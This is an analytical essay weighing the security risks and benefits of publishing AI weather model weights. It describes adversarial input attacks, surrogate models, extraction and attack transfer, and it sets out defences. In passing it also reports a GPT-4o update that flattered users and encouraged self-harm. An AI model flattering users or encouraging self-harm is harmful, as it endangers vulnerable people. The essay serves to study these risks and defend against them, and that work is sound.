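An attacker would still have to get forged readings past any checks the weather service runs before giving measurements to the model, and would have to predict what all the unaffected instruments were about to report. The model may also have learned to discount a reading that disagrees with its neighbours, much as assimilation does, because it was trained on real measurements with all their faults. None of the four attack studies tested a model of this kind, so nobody knows how much protection is lost by removing the assimilation step. ECMWF could measure this by running the same forged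 readings through AI-DOP and its ordinary system.

### Climate projections

A climate projection has no daily input to corrupt, so the attacks on weather forecasts don't work on it, but attackers still have a motive. Mahendran and colleagues point out that climate predictions affect insurance costs and, through the risk of flooding, property prices. Someone might also want to sway public opinion.

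An attacker would have to falsify something other than the weights. The assumed amounts of greenhouse gases are a poor target because they are published and easy to check. Mahendran and colleagues consider corrupting the training data impractical, since a change affects only models trained afterwards and ERA5 is so well documented that alterations would be easy to detect. Alterations would be harder to detect in the training data of a model that imitates one institute's physics-based climate model, because fewer people have copies of those simulations and nobody can check simulations of the future against measurements.

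Climate data archives are a more natural target, and the people in charge of them are best placed to alter them. Schwägerl (2026), in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data*, reports that scientists are preparing to copy large amounts of American climate data to Hamburg because they fear that the Trump administration could meddle with it. Their fear is not evidence that anyone has changed the data. A second copy abroad would make such a change much easier to prove.

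Published weights could help an attacker at the last step, when a model turns a coarse climate projection into a local map of, say, extreme rainfall. Someone with the weights could calculate which slight changes to the coarse data would make one town look safer. They would know the exact input and could spend months on the calculation, and the weather would not reveal the error for decades. But the original data don't change either, so a suspicious user can download them again and rerun the model. A property developer who wants a low estimate of flood risk could more easily pick the most favourable of several genuine projections.

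## Whether withholding the weights would protect forecasts

Withholding a model's weights does nothing to keep forged data out of a forecast. It could only make forged data less effective, because the attacker would find it harder to work out which changes to make. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. To falsify a forecast precisely without making conspicuous changes, an attacker needs the model's gradients.
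2. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can't calculate those gradients.
3. No other model is similar enough to use as a substitute.
4. Some people could get false data into a forecast but couldn't obtain the weights or replace them with a model of their own.

If all four premises are true, withholding the weights would stop the people described in the last one. In a weaker version of the argument, substitutes work, but not as well as the real weights, so withholding the weights still makes an attack less likely to succeed.

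Either way, what counts is the marginal risk, which is the risk that publication adds to what attackers could do without it:

marginal risk = risk if the weights are public − risk if the developer withholds them

Publishing one more model can add little risk even when an attack is dangerous. Publishing the first good weather model may have helped attackers a great deal, but publishing a tenth, trained on the same ERA5 data as the other nine, may hardly help them.

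### Whether an attack needs gradients

The evidence supports this premise fairly well. Deng and colleagues tried an attack without gradients, in which they added random noise to rainfall data many times and kept the version whose forecast came closest to the target. The attack generally missed the target and disturbed the forecast elsewhere. In one example near New York, the best random attempt came about as close to the target as the gradient methods, but it altered the input across the whole map and disturbed the rest of the forecast far more. An attacker who accepts these side effects might therefore succeed without gradients, at least occasionally.

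Ordinary trial and error could take an attacker years because a weather service runs its model so rarely. Imgrund and colleagues think an attacker without gradients would probably need a universal perturbation, one fixed set of changes that works day after day.

Research on improving forecasts suggests that a fixed set of changes would be weak. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), adjusting each of GraphCast's starting states separately removed most of its ten-day error, but adding the average of those adjustments to every starting state cut the error by only 1% to 2%. The adjustments for temperature, wind and geopotential also lost about two thirds of their resemblance to the original within a day and a half. An average of tailored changes isn't the best possible universal perturbation, so a stronger one may exist. But the results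 suggest that most of the effect comes from fitting the changes to the day's weather, for which an attacker needs fresh gradients.

### Other sources of gradients

Imgrund and colleagues write that closed models would "significantly hinder" an attacker, which is true if the attacker has to experiment on the real model. They also point out that an attacker could build an approximate copy, which security researchers call a surrogate model, and calculate gradients on that.

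The easiest surrogate to get is a model that is already public, such as GraphCast, the ancestor of NOAA's upgraded AIGFS. An attacker could fine-tune GraphCast on NOAA's analyses, which are also public, to match the upgraded model more closely. If ECMWF stopped publishing weights, an attacker could still use the published version 2 of AIFS as a surrogate for version 3.

Training a new model on ERA5 is harder, but it now takes much less computing than it used to. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) collects the training times of several older models, and *U-Cast* (2026) gives the figures for GenCast. The newest model in the table below is Astra, an ensemble model. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes it as equal to GenCast in average skill.

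| Model | Grid spacing | Training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | Four networks, each 16 days on 192 V100 chips | *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* |
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 28 days on 32 TPU v4 chips | *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* |
| Keisler's model (2022) | 1° | 5.5 days on one A100 chip | *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 5 days on 32 TPU v5 chips | *U-Cast* |
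| Astra | 0.25° | 56 hours on eight H200 chips | Choi and Hong |

The chips differ greatly in speed, so the times aren't directly comparable. Choi and Hong convert Astra's training to 93.6 days on a single V100, an older chip. Pangu-Weather's training took about 12,300 V100-days, roughly 130 times as many. Astra's training also cost about a tenth as much as GenCast's.

Training for 56 hours on eight chips uses 448 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,800 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The full cost would be higher, because developers usually need many trial runs before the final one and also have to store and process the data. Astra's 75 variables at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2019 would take up about 19 terabytes. Still, two university researchers, Choi and Hong, trained a model that matches one of Google DeepMind's.

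An attacker could also train a coarser model, which takes relatively little computing power. The attack on GenCast used a version with a one-degree grid. *Otter Weather* (2026) puts the training time of ArchesWeather, an existing coarse model, at five days on a single A100. The paper aims to let small groups, such as universities, startups and poorer weather services, train competitive models from scratch, even with one chip. Attackers could use the same methods.

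A surrogate trained on ERA5 resembles the target model only because both imitate the atmosphere. An attacker who wants a closer match could train a copy on the target's published forecasts, a technique security researchers call model extraction. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

Copying a model from its published forecasts may not be slow. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps contains 40 examples of the model turning one state of the atmosphere into the next. A service that runs the model four times a day would publish 160 examples a day, or about 58,000 a year, which is as many six-hour steps as ERA5 provides in 40 years. This comparison overstates how useful the forecasts would be to an attacker, since consecutive forecasts are very alike and one year covers a narrower range of weather than 40. The service might also publish only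 some of the model's variables, or put them on a coarser grid. An ensemble model would be harder to copy than a single-forecast model because it adds randomness at each step. But the attacker could start from a public model and use the forecasts only to fine-tune it. No published study appears to have tried to extract a weather model, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess.

The computers that produce the forecast must hold a copy of the real weights, so an attacker who has broken into a forecasting centre to forge its data may be able to steal them as well. Withholding the weights offers more protection against someone who forges the data elsewhere, such as at a satellite operator, because stealing the weights would require a second break-in.

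Unless attackers steal the weights of a secret model, they can't get its exact gradients, but they can get those of a similar model. The premise that they can't get gradients without the weights is therefore too strong. How much the similar model's gradients help depends on transfer, which is how well a perturbation calculated on one model works on another.

### How well attacks transfer

The most direct evidence comes from *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, a Japanese study of whether small changes to the atmosphere could reduce heavy rain. It used Imgrund and colleagues' attack for comparison. The researchers took 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022 that GenCast had forecast correctly. For each, they used GenCast to calculate temperature and wind changes that would remove the rain from the forecast 12 hours later, then gave the same changes to GraphCast.

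The attack removed 94.9% of the forecast rain in the target areas on GenCast and 47.7% on GraphCast. Every grid point with extreme rain in the original GenCast forecast dropped below the threshold for "extreme", as did 80.8% of those in the GraphCast forecast.

The study describes this as limited transfer, which is reasonable given its purpose. Its researchers wanted changes that would work in the real atmosphere, so losing half the effect was a sign that the attack relied partly on quirks of GenCast. The same result should worry a weather service, because most of the extreme rain still disappeared from GraphCast's forecast even though the attacker never used GraphCast's weights.

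The study's own method transferred slightly better. It steers GenCast's forecast generation so that the altered weather stays closer to what the model would normally generate. At the strongest setting, it removed 84.8% of the rain from GenCast's forecasts and 56.1% from GraphCast's. More realistic changes might therefore be both harder to notice and more effective against a model whose weights are withheld.

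These results have limits. GenCast and GraphCast come from the same developer and were trained on the same reanalysis, so they may be more alike than two models chosen at random. The forecasts covered only 12 hours. The researchers changed the grid directly, and they removed rain but did not try to create a false storm. The attack transferred to GraphCast for events in India and Brazil, but not well enough for a typhoon in Japan.

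Transfer was weaker between two less similar models. Vonich and Hakim gave Pangu-Weather the starting states they had adjusted for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's largest average gain was 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

Part of this loss came from mismatches between the models. GraphCast starts from two states of the atmosphere and Pangu-Weather from one, so the researchers had to discard half of the adjustment. Pangu-Weather also has no input for vertical wind or rainfall, and they had to convert the changes to a finer grid. An attacker who builds a surrogate to resemble a particular target could avoid most of these problems.

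Results from a single case can be misleading. Vonich and Hakim first tested the method on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where the adjustments improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts about as much as GraphCast's. The large gap between the models appeared only when they tried 732 dates. Pu and colleagues found that changes calculated on the AI model FuXi also moved a typhoon in a physics-based model, but they tested few storms, so their result may not hold generally either.

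Attackers may be able to improve transfer by using several surrogates. When Vonich and Hakim kept only the changes that helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two models' average gains narrowed from 64% to 10%. They needed to run Pangu-Weather but didn't need its gradients. An attacker could keep only the changes that produce the false storm in several public models. But Vonich and Hakim checked every change on Pangu-Weather before keeping it, so their experiment doesn't show how well the changes would work on a model that wasn't used in the search, such as a secret one.

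An attacker could also make up for poor transfer by using a larger perturbation. If the effect grows in proportion to the perturbation's size, an attacker who loses half the effect can double the changes. The Japanese study, following Imgrund and colleagues' code, limited the attack to 0.07 in normalised units. That fits the reading of their 0.25% budget as growth in total noise. On this reading, doubling the changes quadruples the added noise. A false forecast of extreme rain would then need just under 0.2%, which is within the budget, and one of extreme wind would need about 0.32%, which is over it. Both attacks would be easier to detect.

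With the real weights, an attacker can at least test how the model will respond to a given input, which is harder to do reliably with a surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, which used a surrogate for the cyclone tracker, warns that an inaccurate one can end the search too early by wrongly indicating success. A surrogate for the whole weather model could fail in the same way, showing a hurricane heading for Florida when the real forecast would show nothing unusual. Comparing the surrogate's everyday forecasts with the published ones would help only a little, because two models can agree about ordinary weather and still respond differently to a perturbation.

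Some surrogate models seem good enough for attacking the public models that researchers have compared. Nobody has tested this on a secret operational model, or measured how well attacks transfer after forged readings have gone through data assimilation. Researchers could get part of the answer from public files by calculating an attack on GraphCast and trying it on NOAA's fine-tuned GraphCastGFS. This would show how much protection a service gets from fine-tuning a public model and keeping the result secret.

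### Who would be stopped

States with their own weather satellites are the attackers best placed to falsify satellite data, and several of them have the expertise to train a good model. Chinese researchers, for example, developed Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Withholding the weights of AIFS or GraphCast's successors would delay such a state somewhat and leave it with a somewhat less accurate model, but would be unlikely to stop it.

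Secrecy might stop only attackers who have access to data but little experience of AI. These could include a dishonest employee of a satellite operator, a criminal group that has bought access to a data network, or a state that has a satellite but few machine-learning specialists. Ready-made weights and published attack code would save them a lot of work.

This group is probably small, for two reasons. To use the weights, they would have to work out which forged readings would survive data assimilation and produce the change they want on the grid, and someone who can do that can probably also fine-tune a public model or find a colleague who can. They also don't need to train a model from scratch while GraphCast and AIFS remain available. Secrecy would stop hardly anyone unless attacks developed on old models transfer badly to new ones, in which case it may stop people who can run a downloaded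 model but can't adapt it to resemble the target.

### Secrecy as a defence

One of the rules for military ciphers that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key, which its users can easily change. Designers of secure systems have largely adopted the principle, because many people come to know a system's design and sooner or later an enemy will too.

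Weights make a poor secret key, although someone who favours restriction could argue that they can serve as one while the architecture stays public. An attacker can get useful gradients from an approximate copy of a weather model, whereas an almost correct key is normally useless. The owner of a compromised key can also generate a new, unrelated one in moments. Retraining a weather model takes days or weeks, and the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses because it learned from the same record of past weather.

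Kerckhoffs's principle allows a weather service to keep its weights secret as an extra obstacle, provided its forecasts would be reasonably safe without that secrecy. But a service that relies on secrecy might spend less on checking its data, and might not find out if someone copied the weights.

### Release can't be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why open release is irreversible, with examples from general-purpose AI. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored an earlier version. OpenAI could do this because users reached the model through its servers. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it has no reliable way to stop people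 using and sharing their copies.

Google and ECMWF could delete their public weather model files, but this would mostly inconvenience honest users, since an attacker could keep an old copy or get one from someone else. The models' Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so people who already have the files can legally keep sharing them. Restricting access can therefore work only for new models.

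A developer who publishes a new model's weights can't take them back if the risk turns out to be large, whereas withheld weights can still be published if it turns out to be small. This is a reason to wait when someone is about to run an experiment that could settle how large the risk is, such as a transfer test. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, since people lose the benefits of the model in the meantime. Irreversibility also matters less for weather models than for many others, because old weights become less useful to an attacker once a forecasting service has replaced its model.

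Withholding the weights protects a new model most if it differs greatly from the models already public. It would do little for another fine-tuned version of GraphCast, because an attacker already has a similar model. It could do more for a model that forecasts directly from observations, such as ECMWF's AI-DOP, because an attacker mostly can't use the gradients of existing public models to find directly which satellite readings to forge. If no similar model were public, the attacker would have to train one on a large archive of raw measurements, which is harder than using ERA5. This protection would last only until another developer published a comparable model.

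### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how withholding compares with protecting the data. Suppose that

yearly risk = a × s

where a is the chance that an attacker gets false data into the forecasting system in a given year, and s is the chance that the attack then works. All the numbers below are invented. An attack works 50% of the time with the real weights and 30% of the time with a surrogate.

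| Policy | Access to data (a) | Success (s) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Withhold the weights | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Publish the weights and halve access to data | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Withhold the weights and halve access to data | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15% |

With these numbers, the marginal risk of publication is 0.2 percentage points a year. Withholding the weights removes two fifths of the original risk, halving access to the data removes half of it, and doing both removes more than either measure alone.

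The 1% has no effect on which policy comes out ahead. If it were 10% or 0.01%, all four risks would change in the same proportion. What decides the comparison is how often a surrogate works compared with the real weights:

risk left after withholding ÷ original risk = success with a surrogate ÷ success with the weights

If a surrogate works 30% of the time and the real weights work 50% of the time, withholding the weights leaves 30/50, or 0.6, of the risk. Halving access to the data leaves 0.5, so withholding is better only if a surrogate works less than half as often as the real weights. Withholding would reduce the yearly risk only to 0.45% if a surrogate worked 45% of the time, but to 0.1% if it worked 10% of the time, which would make withholding much more effective than halving access.

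In experiments, changes designed on one model kept only part of their effect on another. When the attack on GenCast was applied to GraphCast, it kept 81% of its success at bringing grid points below the extreme threshold, but only 50% of its effect on the amount of rain. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments kept 34% of their effect at four days. These figures are not the probability that a real attack would work, which depends on how much the attacker needs to change the forecast. A poor surrogate could be good enough for a trader who only has to shift a wind forecast slightly, but might not be for someone trying to hide a hurricane.

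The calculation also treats access and success as independent, which may understate the benefit of withholding the weights. A state that forges its own satellite data risks exposure, and it might not try if it can't rehearse the attack first. Suppose withholding the weights deterred one attacker in five, so that a fell from 1% to 0.8%. The yearly risk would then be 0.8% × 30%, or 0.24%, slightly lower than the 0.25% from halving access to the data.

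## What is gained by publishing the weights

Withholding a model's weights to hinder attackers also keeps them from honest users. The case for publishing rests on four claims: weather services can run and adapt models they couldn't have trained, outsiders can check how good a model is, defenders learn about its weaknesses, and openness supports the international exchange that forecasting depends on. An objection to all four is that a developer could still deliver much of the benefit by giving away forecasts instead of weights, or by letting approved people use the model under supervision.

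### Adapting GraphCast in the United States

NOAA first ran GraphCast with Google's weights unchanged, then fine-tuned them. According to the open data catalogue of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, NOAA used its own analyses as inputs and ERA5 as the correct answers, for March 2021 to September 2022. NOAA therefore adapted the model with about 17 months of data, after it had originally been trained on 39 years.

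Fine-tuning helps because forecasting centres use different data assimilation systems, so their analyses of the same moment differ slightly but consistently. GraphCast was originally trained on ECMWF's analyses. NOAA reported that fine-tuning improved the model's performance, especially when forecasts started from NOAA's own data (announcement reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *NOAA Deploys New AI-Driven Global Weather Models*).

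NOAA also changed the measure of error used in training, since squared error favours weak, blurred storms. NOAA's *Change Log* calls the problem the "double penalty", because forecasting a strong storm slightly off course counts as two mistakes. Someone with only the forecasts can correct some recurring errors afterwards, but can't retrain the model to stop blurring storms.

This is good evidence that adaptation is worth doing, but weaker evidence for public release. NOAA is a large agency with its own supercomputers and could probably have trained a model itself. It could also have asked Google for the weights under a private agreement.

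### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Poorer countries have more to gain, partly because physics-based models need supercomputers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) notes that some low-income countries' forecasts for the next day are worse than rich countries' forecasts for a week ahead.

Many Indian farmers depend on knowing when the monsoon's continuous rain will start. If they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. The India Meteorological Department has long forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is a poor predictor of when the rain will reach other regions. In 2025 the Ministry of Agriculture sent about 38 million farmers weekly text messages giving the chances that the rains would start locally in each of the coming weeks.

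Two published models contributed to these forecasts: ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses neural networks for smaller processes. Neither was good enough by itself. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, compared the models with what a farmer could work out from past onset dates and the fact that the rains hadn't started yet:

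chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of no onset so far

In one region, past dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. The chance that they start any time after that date is only about 21%, so for a farmer still waiting for rain on 26 June, the chance that it starts within the week rises to about 42%. The AI models didn't reliably forecast better than this calculation more than a week ahead.

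Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the calculation with both models' rainfall forecasts, giving each source more weight at the ranges where it had been most useful. They scored the combination by the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. One week ahead, it did about 15% better than the farmer's calculation over 2000 to 2024, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. In 2025 the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the system predicted the dry period. These results show that the forecasts were accurate, but they don't measure how much the forecasts improved harvests.

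The researchers needed to run the models themselves, though they didn't change the weights. To decide how far to trust each model, they had to know what it would have forecast in earlier years, so they ran it on decades of past weather. They also started NeuralGCM from NOAA's analyses and estimated the inputs that those analyses lacked.

The India Meteorological Department has since launched its own system. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that it covers 3,196 administrative blocks and forecasts the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead. It is unclear whether this system uses published weights.

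### A pilot project in Malawi

A project for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, aimed to enable Malawi to operate AI forecasts independently, according to slides published by WMO (2025). The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) worked with ECMWF and Malawi's weather service to adapt its open-source model Bris to the country. Bris is based on AIFS and adds fine detail over a chosen region.

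The forecasts needed little computing power. Mtilatila and Skålin, writing on behalf of colleagues at both weather services, report in *AI for EW4All in Malawi* that a ten-day forecast took 19 minutes on a desktop Mac and two minutes on part of a data-centre chip. The budget was also small, at 245,000 Swiss francs, according to WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026).

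The forecasts themselves have not yet clearly improved. Mtilatila and Skålin describe early results as comparable to those of ECMWF's own models, but say that forecasts of extremes still need improvement. Those forecasts matter most for warnings. In July 2026 Malawi was still testing the system alongside conventional forecasts, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026).

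Malawi needed more than the weights. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) says the project would have been impossible in the time available without a partnership that began in 2019. A separate fund is spending $3.8 million, more than ten times the cost of the AI project, to repair four of Malawi's weather stations and install its first upper-air station in 15 years. A country with the weights but no trained staff or working instruments would gain much less.

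Mtilatila and Skålin also caution that, because forecasts are now so cheap to produce, a country could end up with many competing sources of warnings. They call for regulations and standards to prevent this.

### When free forecasts are enough

ECMWF and NOAA already publish AI forecasts that anyone can use. A weather service that only wants a good general forecast can download one, and early results from Malawi don't show that running a model locally would give it a better one. Such a service therefore gains little from published weights.

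The case for publishing forecasts instead of weights is weaker where a weather service needs to adapt the model. NOAA fine-tuned a model, which it couldn't have done with forecasts alone. The Indian project is less clear-cut, because a developer could have published forecasts for past years and the researchers could have fitted their statistics to those. But the developer would have had to anticipate the need, choose the right years and forecast far enough ahead. Masiwal and colleagues ran AIFS and NeuralGCM for 35 days, well beyond the two weeks or so of an ordinary AI weather forecast.

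Free forecasts also leave users dependent on the provider's decisions. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run a model on their own machines keep their access and the same version, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. The paper is about language models, but the point matters at least as much for a system like India's, which uses statistics to correct the errors of particular versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM. When ECMWF fixed a fault in AIFS's rainfall forecasts in August 2025, the new version was better, but a correction fitted to the old one might no longer have suited it. A user with the old weights can keep running them until a new correction is ready.

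Having the weights doesn't make a weather service fully independent, though. Malawi's version of Bris depends on global data that others produce, and would be useless within days if every provider stopped publishing analyses. But the weights do let a service switch data suppliers, as the Indian project showed by starting NeuralGCM from NOAA's data.

Supervised access could cover more of these needs than free forecasts can. National weather services are few and easy to identify, so a developer could give them the weights under a confidential agreement that allows fine-tuning. That would probably have served both NOAA and Malawi. But a provider can end a private agreement after a change of policy or a dispute between governments, while it can't revoke a Creative Commons licence from someone who already has the files.

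### Checking a model's record

Anyone can check a model's everyday accuracy by comparing its published forecasts with the weather that followed. Forecasts of rare events are harder to check because there are few cases to compare. The monsoon arrives once a year, and most of the models that Masiwal and colleagues tested had trained on data up to about 2018, which left six monsoons for a fair test. With the weights, the researchers could also run the models on 1965 to 1978, before most of the training data begin. That gave them 14 more monsoons, though the starting conditions were less reliable because there was little satellite data from those years.

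These tests exposed several faults. FuXi sometimes forecast no onset for an entire summer. GraphCast's forecasts more than two weeks ahead were worse than simply using the average onset date. All the ensemble models were overconfident, giving probabilities that were too high for how often the event occurred. The University of Chicago's announcement, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, says that NeuralGCM and AIFS "best predicted the monsoon". Masiwal and colleagues, however, found that no model was consistently best, and chose those two partly because they were quick to run.

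The study also included FuXi-S2S, a model whose weights weren't public. Its developers had released forecasts for 2002 to 2021, but only three of those years were suitable for a fair test. In those three years, the model's probabilities were worse than the historical average. It did better over a longer period that overlapped with its training data. The researchers couldn't tell whether the poor result reflected a real fault in the model or just too few years of data, and they give this as a reason to publish weights. They also couldn't have used the model for the farmers' forecasts, because outsiders couldn't run it on current weather.

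The developer could have solved part of this problem by publishing more forecasts. The same study evaluated ECMWF's physics-based model entirely from past forecasts that ECMWF had published for 2004 to 2023. But outsiders can use past forecasts only to measure accuracy. They can't use them to test how a model reacts to noise in its input, as Lehmann and colleagues did, or to find which inputs caused a forecast error. A developer could run such tests for outsiders on request, but it would then decide which tests to allow, even when the results were likely to embarrass it.

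Publishing the weights doesn't make every test practical. GenCast took around 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, so Masiwal and colleagues ran it on fewer years and left it out of the farmers' forecasts, even though it was among the most accurate. Solaiman and colleagues argue more generally that releasing a model helps only those with the computing power and skills to use it.

### Learning about weaknesses

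Imgrund and colleagues found their attack on GenCast because they could download the model. They then began disclosing the attack to GenCast's developers, hoping to work with them on countermeasures, and published their code so that others could test how robust weather models are. They don't report what came of the disclosure.

The white paper that Mahendran and colleagues wrote for ECMWF discusses the attack in detail, so a European forecasting centre could learn from a weakness in Google's model. If Google had kept GenCast closed and found the problem itself, it might have told nobody.

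Public weights let people with different backgrounds look for security problems that meteorologists hadn't considered. Supervised testing, in which a developer gives chosen researchers full access before deciding whether to publish, is a reasonable alternative. Those researchers can look for the same weaknesses, but the developer has to suspect a problem first. Imgrund and colleagues explain that leading weather models were generally open because nobody had raised significant security concerns. Without such concerns, a developer would have had little reason to arrange supervised tests.

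A more serious difficulty is that nobody yet has a good fix. When researchers report a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually fix it with an update. But Imgrund and colleagues say that no weather model comes with a proven guarantee against such attacks, and that training one to resist them would probably cost too much or make its forecasts worse. Meanwhile, anyone can download the attack code. Publication therefore helps defenders only if they respond in other ways, such as protecting their data or relying less on a single model. Imgrund and colleagues advise services to delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted, advice that would apply to closed models too.

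### International exchange

No country can measure the whole atmosphere by itself. WMO's 2021 Unified Data Policy requires member states to share "core" data, including basic weather observations, free of charge and without conditions on use, and encourages them to share other data. ECMWF placed its full catalogue of real-time forecasts under the CC BY 4.0 licence in October 2025, though it still charges for some delivery services.

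Neither policy requires anyone to publish a trained model, but fairness is an argument for doing so. AI weather models learn from ERA5, which draws on decades of measurements from around the world. If a few companies and rich countries kept the resulting models to themselves, other countries might see less reason to go on sharing their measurements, and everyone's forecasts would get worse.

There is little evidence that countries would share fewer observations if weights were withheld. Weather services exchanged observations for decades while keeping much of their forecasting software under licence, as the UK's Met Office did with its Unified Model. Countries that share measurements mainly want good forecasts in return, and a forecasting centre can provide those without releasing the weights. European weather services also develop AI models together, including Bris, using a shared set of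 tools called Anemoi. A group like this could share weights among its members without publishing them.

The argument is stronger against secrecy that extends to data as well as models. An attacker who can't get a model's weights may be able to train a substitute on the ERA5 reanalysis or on the target model's published forecasts. To prevent this, weather services would have to restrict reanalyses and forecasts too. That would take away the data that Malawi and the Indian researchers relied on, and would conflict directly with the principle of free exchange. Withholding only the weights would harm free exchange far less, but an attacker might still be able to train a substitute.

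### The trade-off between transparency and security

Mahendran and colleagues treat this as a familiar trade-off. Transparency helps people correct errors, understand a model and build services on it, and lets other researchers contribute. But details about a model's inputs, design and weaknesses can also help an attacker. Methods that explain a forecast can help an attacker too, because an explanation can reveal how close the model was to predicting something else.

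A white paper commissioned by ECMWF concludes that publishing such information is "not inherently problematic", because an attacker would in most cases still need a security breach. ECMWF publishes its own models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Two of the three named reviewers work there, though the views are the authors' own.

The white paper is right that the weights alone can't change a forecast, since an attacker would also have to get false data into the system. This doesn't settle how much the weights would help an attacker who managed that, but it may mean the total risk is small. If attackers can seldom get false data in, withholding the weights removes very little risk, while weather services and researchers lose the use of the model every year. The strength of the white paper's argument therefore depends on how well forecasting centres and satellite operators protect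 their data, and nobody has measured how often attackers could get past those protections.

The words "in most cases" also allow for an important exception, because a state can falsify readings from its own satellites without a breach. Withholding the weights might not stop such a state either, because it could often train a substitute.

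## Release options and defences that do not rely on secrecy

Instead of publishing everything or nothing, developers can publish a research version and keep the operational weights private, publish the weights late, give them only to vetted users, or let people run the model on a hosted service. These options protect only forecasts made with unpublished weights. If a small weather service uses the public version of a model, an attacker can still download the same weights.

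Other defences work even when the attacker has the weights. They involve comparing forecasts, making models less sensitive to tampering, or protecting the measurements.

### Between full release and none

If only a research version is public, outsiders have a model closely related to the operational one. An attacker can't calculate the operational model's exact gradients or test attacks on it, but can use the research version as a good surrogate. Honest users can't examine the model that produces their forecasts. NOAA's AIGFS seems to have been in this position since July 2026, although NOAA may not have intended this as a security measure.

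A developer could make the public version less useful to attackers by training it separately from the private one, with different random starting weights. For AIFS Single, that would take roughly another four days on 16 processors. But both versions would learn from the same record of past weather, so an attack on one might work almost as well on the other.

Delayed release keeps attackers a version behind. Google DeepMind put WeatherNext 2 into service in October 2025 and published its weights ten months later, about a month before Google launched WeatherNext 3. Whatever the reason for the delay, outsiders lacked the weights for most of the time that WeatherNext 2 was the newest version. Delays also mean that people who run the model themselves get corrections late. If ECMWF had published its August 2025 correction to AIFS's rainfall forecasts ten months late, outsiders would have had to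 use the faulty version until June 2026.

If a developer gives the weights only to vetted users, an attacker has to pass the vetting, steal a copy or persuade a recipient to share one. A single leak ends the protection. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking the file in a given year, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and 85% with 190, roughly the number of WMO members. Vetters might also have to approve some of the most likely attackers, because a state with its own weather satellites usually has a national weather service with a good case for receiving the model. Contract terms may not restrain such a state. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models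 even though the licence prohibited it.

If a developer shares the weights only with a vetted group, honest users outside the group get no access, and those inside it depend on the developer to keep granting it. No developer of a leading AI weather model appears to have chosen this option, though the Met Office has long licensed its physics-based Unified Model in a similar way.

Google offers WeatherNext models through a hosted service. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the host of a model can monitor its use, limit how often each person runs it, and block users. Limits on runs matter most if users can supply their own starting conditions, since an attacker can then experiment. At a minute per forecast, 1,000 trials take about 17 hours without a limit, but 50 days if each account gets 20 custom runs a day, and by then the early results are out of date. Someone with many accounts could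 go faster. Honest users can fine-tune the model only if the host allows it, and they have to show the host their data, which would deter an armed force with secret measurements.

### Checking against physics-based forecasts

NOAA already has a check on its AI forecasts in its hybrid ensemble, which combines 31 AI members with 31 physics-based ones. The ensemble runs four times a day and forecasts ten days ahead, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. NOAA promotes it for its accuracy, but it could also help expose an attack.

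Imagine that an attacker puts a false storm into all the AI members and none of the others. The ensemble as a whole gives the storm a 50% chance, which looks like ordinary uncertainty, but the members divide exactly by type of model. If the two groups differed only by chance, the gap between their storm probabilities would typically be about

√(p(1 − p) × 2/31)

where p is the storm's probability in the whole ensemble. For p = 0.5 this is 0.13, and the actual gap of 1 is nearly eight times as large. The same calculation works for a storm that the attacker has hidden from the AI members. A real alarm would have to allow for the usual differences between the two kinds of model, such as their different skill at forecasting cyclone strength.

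The physics-based model has to run every time, because a check triggered only by forecasts of extreme weather would miss a hidden storm, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. This uses up most of the computing that AI saves. Small weather services can avoid running the model themselves by downloading physics-based forecasts from ECMWF or NOAA.

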